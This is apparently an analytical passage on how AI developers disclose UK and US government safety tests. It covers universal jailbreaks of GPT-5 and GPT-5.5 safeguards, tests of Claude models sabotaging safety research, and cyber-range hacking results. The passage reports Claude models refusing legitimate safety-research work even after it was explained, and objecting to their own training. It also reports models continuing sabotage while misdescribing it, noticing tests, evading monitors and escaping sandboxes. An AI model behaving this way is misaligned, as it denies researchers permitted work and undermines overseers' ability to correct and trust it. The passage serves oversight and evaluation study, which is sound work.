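The restructuring is the best available sign of how serious the weaknesses were, because a company is unlikely to rebuild its defences over a minor fault. Anthropic did not say how many findings there were or how many hours the testing took, and it did not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. It wrote that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, so some of them affected filters protecting models already on sale, but it did not say which.

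Later that month Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike either company's earlier documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reproduces UK AISI's summary of its findings. The institute had received an early snapshot of the model on 22 September, at most a little over a week before release, and Anthropic thanked it for responding "on fairly short notice". The summary covers the model's behaviour, including its habit of remarking that it was being tested, but not jailbreaks. The outcome is still "developer only", although the summary is in the testers' own words and includes their warning that the results were preliminary.

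### The institutes' own notices

On the same day as the companies' posts, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed them, directed readers to them, and credited both companies with providing the access the work needed. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September and did the same. Neither notice contains a number, a description of any flaw or a judgement on whether the repairs worked, and neither institute appears to have published its own report on any of these safeguard tests.

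In the terms used for the 2024 reports, this is an "echo". It is weak evidence that the posts are accurate, because two government bodies are unlikely to recommend an account of their own work that they know to be false, and NIST described the posts as setting out concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. But the institutes did not say that the accounts were complete, and UK AISI did not repeat the view OpenAI had attributed to it, that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. That view is the closest thing to a government verdict on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, and it is public only in OpenAI's paraphrase.

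### Judging findings that only the company released

The companies decided which findings to print but published no explanation of how they chose. OpenAI included the institutes' jailbreaks of GPT-5 but left out their results on hacking and biology. There are good reasons for secrecy in this field, and a company can state them, as Anthropic did in the Sonnet 4.5 card. According to the card, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, the results are not published, and the agency shares only high-level findings with the company to protect sensitive information. Neither company gave a comparable reason for leaving out the institutes' ability tests.

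OpenAI's GPT-5 system card summarised the conclusions of METR's assessment, and METR published a full report with its reasoning, including examples of the model cheating on tasks. Readers could therefore check OpenAI's summary against the report. They had no similar report on UK AISI's safeguard work.

Readers have more reason to believe OpenAI about the flaws than about the fixes. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and the institute could have objected if the description was wrong. The claim that the flaws were "all patched" is reassuring, but nobody outside the company publicly confirmed it. Even if the claim is honest, it may mean only that the original attack no longer works, while a slightly altered version still might.

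Other parts of OpenAI's card raised the same difficulty. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review from the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, noted that OpenAI had not stated whether it met its own standard for security at the High level, and called such a claim "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The point applies equally to patches. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the detailed card and the extensive outside testing as a model for other developers. The two judgements are compatible, since a company can disclose more than its competitors and still make main claims that outsiders cannot check.

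OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* later listed what outside evaluations increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. By that standard, OpenAI's 2025 accounts of the British safeguard tests describe access well, but they do not identify the series of prototypes the institute attacked, and they omit the hours spent and the retest results. The methods should stay secret when the subject is a working jailbreak, but OpenAI could publish the hours and retest results without revealing how the jailbreak works.

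Disclosing unfavourable results still has value, as the two companies' system cards illustrate. A reader comparing the Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 cards in August 2025 would have found a jailbreak through every layer of OpenAI's defences and no mention of the same institutes finding weaknesses in Anthropic's. This was no evidence that Claude was better protected, because the Opus 4 card did not mention the safeguard tests. Five weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that government testers had found several universal jailbreaks against its filters too.

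GPT-5's card was therefore the better evidence, because it disclosed a real weakness while OpenAI was still fixing it. This does not show which model was safer, since the testers' time and access may have differed. Disclosing some weaknesses also does not mean that a company has disclosed them all. The ChatGPT Agent card openly described seven attacks but did not mention the flaws that CAISI later found in the product customers were using.

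Selective disclosure can also mislead through its timing. Except for the GPT-5 jailbreaks and the last of Anthropic's five examples, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly described weaknesses alongside the improvements made in response. A responsible company that fixes flaws before discussing them would do this, but so would a company that had left other flaws open and unmentioned. Readers couldn't distinguish the two from the published text, and only the institutes could tell which was true.

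Without revealing any attack, UK AISI could state how many of the weaknesses it reported had been retested, on which version, and how many could still be exploited. Anthropic had already shown, in the Sonnet 4.5 card, that a developer can print an institute's summary verbatim within days of the tests.

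## Tests of whether Claude models sabotage safety research

Anthropic included another summary from UK AISI in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. This time the institute also published a full report on the same tests, so readers could compare it with the one-page summary in the card. The tests checked whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research by deliberately doing bad work. AI companies already use their models for such research, and a model that undermined it could make later models more dangerous without anyone noticing.

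UK AISI published a short post, *Investigating models for misalignment*, on 26 November, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the details in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They could read the Claude models' full written reasoning, but not GPT-5's.

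### How the tests worked

The institute built the tests on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model examines another. The examining model plays the human users and makes up the results of any software the other model tries to run. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, for example after a refusal. Souly and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the examiner throughout, so the institute tested Anthropic's models with an Anthropic tool and an Anthropic model, though it used its own scenarios and human review.

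Petri's simulations were often unconvincing because the examiner invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results. The staff therefore wrote a detailed set-up that imitated how Anthropic might use Claude Code, its programming assistant, internally.

The staff built each scenario by choosing a research purpose, a method, whether the model was working on itself or on a different model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. The purposes included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less quick to report its users to the authorities. The methods included writing training data and summarising experiments. For comparison, the staff also used ordinary research goals, such as making a model better at mathematics.

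A separate model graded the conversations for sabotage, and people reviewed what it flagged. The case study reports its results as percentages but doesn't state how many conversations they are based on.

### What the institute found

UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The automated grader flagged a small share of conversations, but staff reviewed some of these and judged those to be false alarms. In most of the reviewed conversations, the model had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. Staff could not completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

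Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research. They objected that a model's self-preservation was sometimes valid, that they should not take part in their own training, or that a change was too broad to make without human approval. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, while whether the model was working on itself made no difference to the overall refusal rate. GPT-5 hardly ever refused, and Opus 4.1 refused much less often than the two newer Claude models.

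The models also refused work outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the institute's staff format text describing these scenarios. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use, until a researcher wrote a note explaining why the work was important, and Opus 4.5 refused even with the note.

Refusals weaken the sabotage result, because when a model openly declines a task, the test can't show whether it would have sabotaged the work. The examiner could rewind and try again, which recovered some of these cases.

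The staff also measured evaluation awareness. They counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test, and separately asked models to tell simulated conversations from real ones taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code.

When the staff replayed ordinary programming tasks in their simulation, the models could barely distinguish them from the originals. The best score was 62%, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, and models often pointed out that the situations were more sensitive than the everyday work used for comparison. The staff had made the surroundings mostly realistic, but models could still recognise the test from the tasks themselves.

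GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but this is weak evidence that it didn't notice. The staff couldn't see its reasoning and did not ask it to pick out the simulations, and it writes less text than the Claude models while using tools.

### What the Opus 4.5 card kept and dropped

Anthropic reproduced UK AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words. The statement included the main result, the refusals and how often models mentioned being tested. Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The statement also repeated, almost word for word, the institute's warnings about evaluation awareness, the small number of scenarios and the fact that it had tested only one kind of risk.

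The statement left out an important caveat from the case study, that the tests might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of not being caught. The card stated that models struggled to spot the simulation on "benign tasks" and that Opus 4.5 was 2–3% better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. It did not state that both models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use.

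There is no sign that Anthropic cut these points. The tests began on 13 November and lasted eight days. The institute wrote the statement within days of finishing them and may have shortened the text itself. Its own post two days after the release included both points.

Anthropic reported that the released version of Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less than the snapshot that the institute tested, but talked somewhat more about being tested. It saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage and expected that the same tests would again find no sabotage. The institute's published figures for evaluation awareness are therefore probably a little too low for the released model.

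In the terms used for the earlier cases, the case study agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage and adds reasons to trust it less.

### Opus 4.6 and awareness that goes unmentioned

Early in 2026, UK AISI tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Anthropic again printed the institute's statement, this time with the previously missing caveat that a model might wait until it was sure it wouldn't be caught. The institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. Its blog has no post on these tests, so the outcome is "developer only", though the system card is fuller than the one for Opus 4.5.

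| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The institute found no sabotage. But of the models tested, Opus 4.6 least often mentioned that it was being tested, yet was the best at recognising tests when asked. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Anthropic reached a similar view from its own research, writing that the model was "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

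The rate at which a model mentions testing also varies between rounds. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in at least 26.5% of cases in November, but in only 11.4% a few months later. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the scenarios or the way the institute counted, and rates from different rounds can't be compared directly.

Apollo Research, the private group that had tested o1, faced the same problem with early checkpoints of Opus 4.6. It found no severe misbehaviour, but the model talked so often about being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment, whereas UK AISI reported a result with warnings. Apollo told Anthropic that its testing should not count as evidence in either direction.

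### The April 2026 round

UK AISI's post *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, describes a larger set of 297 scenarios in which the model had to complete a whole task without human help. The institute tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. No model began sabotaging research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the work, so their lack of unprompted sabotage is more informative than the same result in 2025.

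The institute also added a continuation test. A separate model wrote the beginning of a task in which an AI assistant had already reasoned about sabotage and started it. The institute cut this transcript off at various points and gave it to the tested model as the history of the task so far. The tested model could then report and correct the problem, or continue the sabotage.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
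|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively continued the sabotage | 7% | Never | 3% | 4% |
| When continuing, gave an account that did not match its reasoning | 65% | Does not apply | 5% | 8% |
| Mentioned being tested in the unprompted scenarios | 12% | – | 0% | 16% |
| Told replayed ordinary tasks from real ones when asked | 78% | – | 76% | 66% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, before Opus 4.7 came out. The other figures for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are the same in the card and the institute's post. Anthropic noted that most of the Mythos Preview results came from an early version of the model.

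In this passage of the card, Anthropic attributed the tests only to "additional external partners", without naming UK AISI, although the figures match the institute's and the text uses British spelling in places. Readers had no direct way of knowing that the results came from a government body until the institute published its post 20 days later.

In other respects the card discloses more than the post. It reports that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, which the post omits. It gives figures for how well each model recognised the simulation, while the post says only that all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. It also includes the warning that a model might sabotage research only extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it would not be detected.

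UK AISI wrote that the continuation results "warrant close attention" and that it did not know why Mythos Preview so often misdescribed what it was doing. Anthropic said it was disappointed but believed this was a fairly narrow weakness in a model that had otherwise become less likely to compromise research of its own accord.

Both agreed that the continuation test is indirect evidence, because a model in real use would face this situation only if some model had already started the sabotage. UK AISI argued that this could happen in a company where one model takes over a task from another. It left open whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

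Anthropic and UK AISI may have reached different results on how often Opus 4.7 refuses research tasks. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of Anthropic's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7 refused more of these tasks than Opus 4.6, though not often enough to matter in practice. UK AISI found almost no refusals by Opus 4.7 and described this as an improvement on earlier models. Anthropic and UK AISI may have used different tasks.

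### Why a rate of zero is weak evidence

A few hundred trials cannot rule out rare sabotage, even if a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing one run of all 297 scenarios without an incident. The same model would sabotage dozens of tasks if a company gave it thousands of research tasks.

A model could also try to avoid detection by misbehaving only occasionally. Anthropic tested this in a toy exercise where Opus 4.5 had to misbehave at least once without being caught by checks on 10% of its outputs. The model could do this only when it was used very few times, unless Anthropic let it reason in private. With private reasoning, it succeeded 63.3% of the time across 1,000 uses. Anthropic found this reassuring because it can normally read the model's reasoning.

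Evaluation awareness makes sabotage even harder to detect. If a model takes a share *p* of the scenarios for tests and never sabotages those, but sabotages the rest at a rate *r*, testers will observe an average rate of (1 − *p*) × *r*. If the model recognises nine scenarios in ten and sabotages 5% of the rest, that rate is 0.5%, and there is more than one chance in five that 297 trials will show no sabotage. If it recognises every scenario, testers will see no sabotage whatever *r* is.

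Nobody knows the value of *p*. It can't be worked out from the recognition scores, because they measure what a model can tell when asked, and a model busy with a task may never consider the question. The scores do suggest the problem is growing. On replayed ordinary tasks, the best model scored 62% in November 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 78% by April.

Souly and colleagues partly defend their method by arguing that a model made suspicious by an unusually sensitive task should be just as suspicious when it meets the same task in real work, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This holds only if real and simulated tasks are alike. They acknowledge that companies probably do not yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks in the scenarios, so a model would have good reason to think such a task was a test. That reason would disappear once companies gave models many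 such tasks.

A model might also recognise a test and behave no differently. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which can alter a model's internal workings. According to thezvi, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to monitoring in Opus 4.7, the model deceived people more often, though still rarely. The card, as quoted in the newsletter Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, describes the increase as larger than in recent earlier models. Suppressing these signals may disturb other things in the model too, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 behaved well for UK AISI because it knew it was being tested. But it is a reason not to conclude from its clean record in both sabotage tests that it is safer than Mythos Preview.

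The 7% for Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to test awareness. A model that wanted to look good in a test would have reported the sabotage, so awareness would normally lower that figure. Awareness could raise it if the model treated the scenario as fiction and played along, but the model mentioned being tested in only 2.2% of the continuation trials.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that if models can tell when they are being evaluated, test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model talked about being tested more than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, according to thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.8*. To compensate, Anthropic relied on trial use by its own staff and on test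 environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real work.

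## Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview for both hacking ability and sabotage. It published the hacking results in April 2026, and within weeks it published results from much the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers could then compare the two companies' models, which system cards rarely allow because developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones.

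Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of its hacking ability, and instead offered it to selected organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and relied on safeguards to stop misuse.

### How UK AISI tests hacking ability

The institute has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and later built cyber ranges. Its capture-the-flag tasks have four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. There were 95 of these tasks by the time of the GPT-5.5 tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The harder ones, which the institute built with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, cover skills such as analysing a program without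 its source code, exploiting memory errors and attacking weak cryptography.

A model gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the average success rate. At the two harder levels, each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task.

UK AISI also built two cyber ranges for multi-step attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and imitates an industrial site's network, with the equipment's control system as the target.

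Each attempt on a range can use up to 100 million tokens. The institute counts how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The average helps compare models that never finish.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much token limits affect scores, using UK AISI's data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, along with tests in mathematics, medicine and programming. They found that newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets, because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next. They recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, as UK AISI does for The Last Ones.

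### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The research group Epoch AI noted in its review of the evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that Anthropic claimed a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. The company set up Project Glasswing, which gave partner organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws in their software.

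Anthropic supported these claims with three tests. One used 35 tasks from Cybench, the public collection that US AISI had used in 2024, and Mythos Preview solved every task on all ten attempts. Another was CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The third test used flaws in the web browser Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts and found that it could reliably pick the most promising flaws and build attacks on them. Almost every success depended on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic repeated the test without them. The test copy of the browser lacked some of its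 protections, including the sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A success in this test would therefore not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

Anthropic also included a page on cyber tests that unnamed "external partners" ran on an early snapshot of the model. The snapshot was the first model to solve one of the partners' private cyber ranges, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert "over 10 hours". It failed on another range that simulated an industrial environment. UK AISI was almost certainly one of the partners, because these details match its tests and OpenAI later described its ranges in very similar words. Anthropic did not state how many attempts the model made or how many succeeded.

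### UK AISI's April results

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert capture-the-flag tasks. The model was also the first to solve The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that an attacker must cross to reach the industrial controls, so the result reveals little about whether it could attack the controls. The institute noted that the model was still improving on the ranges as it neared the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected a higher limit to raise its scores.

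The institute agreed with Anthropic that Mythos Preview was a clear step up, and added success rates and a comparison with other companies' models. It also gave a better idea of how hard the cyber range The Last Ones is. Anthropic's "over 10 hours" is consistent with the institute's 20 hours, but it makes the range look about half as long.

Anthropic's card, unlike the institute's post, included tests in which the model tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The model was very good at escaping through known weaknesses but found no new way out of a sandbox that was up to date and properly set up. The card also described the version the institute tested as "early". The institute's post called it simply Mythos Preview, so readers who had not seen the card had no reason to think that a stronger version existed.

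UK AISI's results do not settle Anthropic's main claim, about zero-days in widely used software, because the institute tests models on systems it built with deliberate weaknesses. The failed sandbox escape is at most weak evidence against the claim, since it involved only one kind of target and an early version of the model.

Epoch AI looked for other evidence on the claim, and the evidence it found was much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The index includes UK AISI's tasks and ranges, so it is not fully independent of the institute's findings.

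Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

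### The newer checkpoint

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April. If so, the partners already had the stronger model when the institute published its April report on the weaker one. The report was accurate about the version tested but understated the capabilities of the version in use.

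With only ten attempts, the newer checkpoint would have done this much better on The Last Ones by luck almost one time in five, even if the two checkpoints were equally good at it. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower three times, which the early one never did, and that makes luck a much less likely explanation. UK AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can jump between versions without any new release. A report on a pre-release checkpoint can therefore be out of date when it is published.

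Anthropic wrote that it ran its own tests on the final snapshot unless it stated otherwise. Its system card therefore combined Anthropic's results for the final model with outside testers' results for an earlier one, so the failures in the outside tests may not have applied to the released model.

### GPT-5.5 beside Mythos Preview

UK AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 within three weeks of the model's release. The table gives its results for both models.

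| Test | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones solved | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in May) |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | – | About 22 of 32 |
| Cooling Tower solved | No | 3 of 10 | No |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve The Last Ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, never finished the range and scored 52.4% on the expert tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. According to The Decoder, the institute saw GPT-5.5's result as a sign that hacking ability was emerging from general improvements in reasoning, programming and working without help. If that is right, other developers' models will acquire these skills even if their makers don't aim for them.

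Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks in the April report and 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is that the institute changed the set of tasks, or reran some of them, between the two reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the later figures as results on the expert tasks in the institute's "advanced suite". The newer checkpoint does not explain the difference, because a stronger version should have scored higher and the comparison still gave Mythos Preview the early checkpoint's result of 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones.

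Only Mythos Preview's 68.6% should be compared with GPT-5.5's 71.4%, because the institute published the two figures together. Using the 73% instead would put Mythos Preview ahead. The institute said the gap between the two models was within the margin of error.

Some readers concluded that Anthropic had been too cautious. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that OpenAI's comparable model was generally available. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the restricted release, or that a shortage of computing power might have been the real reason for it. In remarks about Mythos reprinted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "fear-based marketing" as probably the most effective way to justify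 keeping AI in a few hands.

The tie is weaker evidence for that view than it looked, because GPT-5.5 had tied with the early checkpoint. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy to separate the best models. In its May post, UK AISI estimated the longest task each model could complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Only six tasks in the collection would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit.

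Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was much better than GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests of exploiting flaws. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the earlier trend and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Anthropic's caution therefore had more support than the institute's first comparison suggested, although Epoch AI's conclusion does not establish how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws.

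### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, rates the model High for cybersecurity but below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI published a longer summary of UK AISI's tests than it had in its 2024 and 2025 system cards. The summary included scores, margins of error and the result on The Last Ones, all of which readers can check against the institute's own publications.

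| Result for GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card | UK AISI's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on expert tasks | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones solved | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Best result by another model on that range | 3 of 10, model not named | 3 of 10 by Mythos Preview, then 6 of 10 by its newer checkpoint |
| Industrial range | Not solved | Not solved |

OpenAI and the institute published different numbers for GPT-5.5, but they support the same conclusion. The percentages for expert tasks are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. If that is how the institute ran the test, GPT-5.5 succeeded 70 times in the results OpenAI printed and 75 times in the institute's report, compared with 72 for Mythos Preview. This would explain why OpenAI described GPT-5.5's average as the second highest of any model, while the institute's report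 put it first. OpenAI gave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a five-point change means very little.

The results on The Last Ones are just as compatible. A model with a 20% chance of solving the range on each attempt will solve it one to three times in ten attempts about 77% of the time. The May figure might also be for a different version of the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels the OpenAI model in the institute's May chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, although the institute calls it GPT-5.5 in its text.

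In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert tasks at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. The institute later published an average success rate for GPT-5.5, a stricter measure, that is also 71.4%. Someone comparing the two documents quickly could conclude that GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4. Both documents give GPT-5.4's average success rate as 52.4%.

UK AISI's findings fit a High rating, but they can't show whether GPT-5.5 is below Critical, because that threshold concerns well-protected targets and the institute's ranges had no active protection. OpenAI relied mostly on its own tests for that judgement. In the most demanding one, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, for up to several days at a time. It found some promising memory errors but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model was poor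 at judging which leads deserved more work.

OpenAI also ran 15 simulated network attacks and counted each as passed if GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 14, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributed the improvement to greater persistence, and argued that GPT-5.5 was still below Critical because it had limited success with new flaws.

Two other outside testers reported similar results to OpenAI. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the company's 11 long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 26% across all 11, while GPT-5.4 solved 5, with an average of 9%. Irregular also helped build UK AISI's harder tasks, so its findings are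 not entirely independent of the institute's.

UK AISI agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.5 was highly capable at hacking, and also compared it with a named competitor. Only OpenAI has published the evidence for rating it below Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, applied OpenAI's scale to both companies' models and put Mythos Preview at Critical and GPT-5.5 at High. He argued that GPT-5.5 is very good at separate, well-defined tasks but cannot plan and combine them as Mythos Preview can. The institute's first results showed no such gap, so the case for it depends on Anthropic's own work and on the later tests of the newer checkpoint.

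### Ranges without defenders

UK AISI warned that its ranges are easier targets than real networks. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network and is instructed to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI attributed nearly the same conclusion to the institute in GPT-5.5's system card.

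The warning matters because these models seem weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at network attacks and 92% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 54% at evasion. Irregular also saw a lack of skill in operational security, the care an attacker takes to stay hidden. UK AISI's ranges do not test these skills, so success on the ranges probably overstates what the model could do against an alert defender.

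One of OpenAI's 15 simulations comes closer to a defended network. The model must learn and evade the network's detection rules, and the system temporarily locks it out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this simulation, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. But a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and in a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

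Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI found that scores on the ranges were still rising at the token limit, and it used fairly simple software to run the models. A criminal group could spend more on each attempt and choose its victims. A success rate of 3 in 10 would be low for an attacker targeting one particular company, but enough for one willing to try many badly protected companies.

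In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the US research organisation RAND reported that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target. A company that only partly repairs its systems after an attack could therefore be easier to attack again. RAND also argued that tests need active defenders, because models may soon solve cyber ranges without them so reliably that the scores mean little.

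UK AISI agreed, writing in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. It planned new ranges with monitoring, detection software and staff who respond to attacks as they happen. The newer checkpoint solved both existing ranges within weeks.

The test network was undefended, which makes the scores less useful for predicting real attacks than for comparing the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 faced the same network, so their ranking is fair for that setting. It might not hold on a defended network, where a stealthy model could beat a more persistent one.

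### The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5's abilities posed a greater risk to the public than Mythos Preview's because anyone could use GPT-5.5. OpenAI used the same kinds of safeguards against hacking as it had for biology in ChatGPT Agent: refusals, two automatic monitors and account bans. It reserves the most sensitive uses for vetted customers through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

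UK AISI attacked these safeguards before the release and, according to OpenAI's system card, found a universal jailbreak. It drew forbidden content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in long tasks where the model uses software tools. The institute's experts developed it in six hours.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute was meant to check the result, but it could not confirm that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

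The institute's account, as summarised by The Decoder, matches the card on the six hours, the range of requests and the missing confirmation. But The Decoder reports that the configuration problem was in "the deployed version", while OpenAI wrote that it was in the version provided to UK AISI. If OpenAI's wording is right, the fault was in the test copy and is not evidence of a problem in the version customers used. OpenAI did not explain the problem, or why it did not give the institute a working copy before the release.

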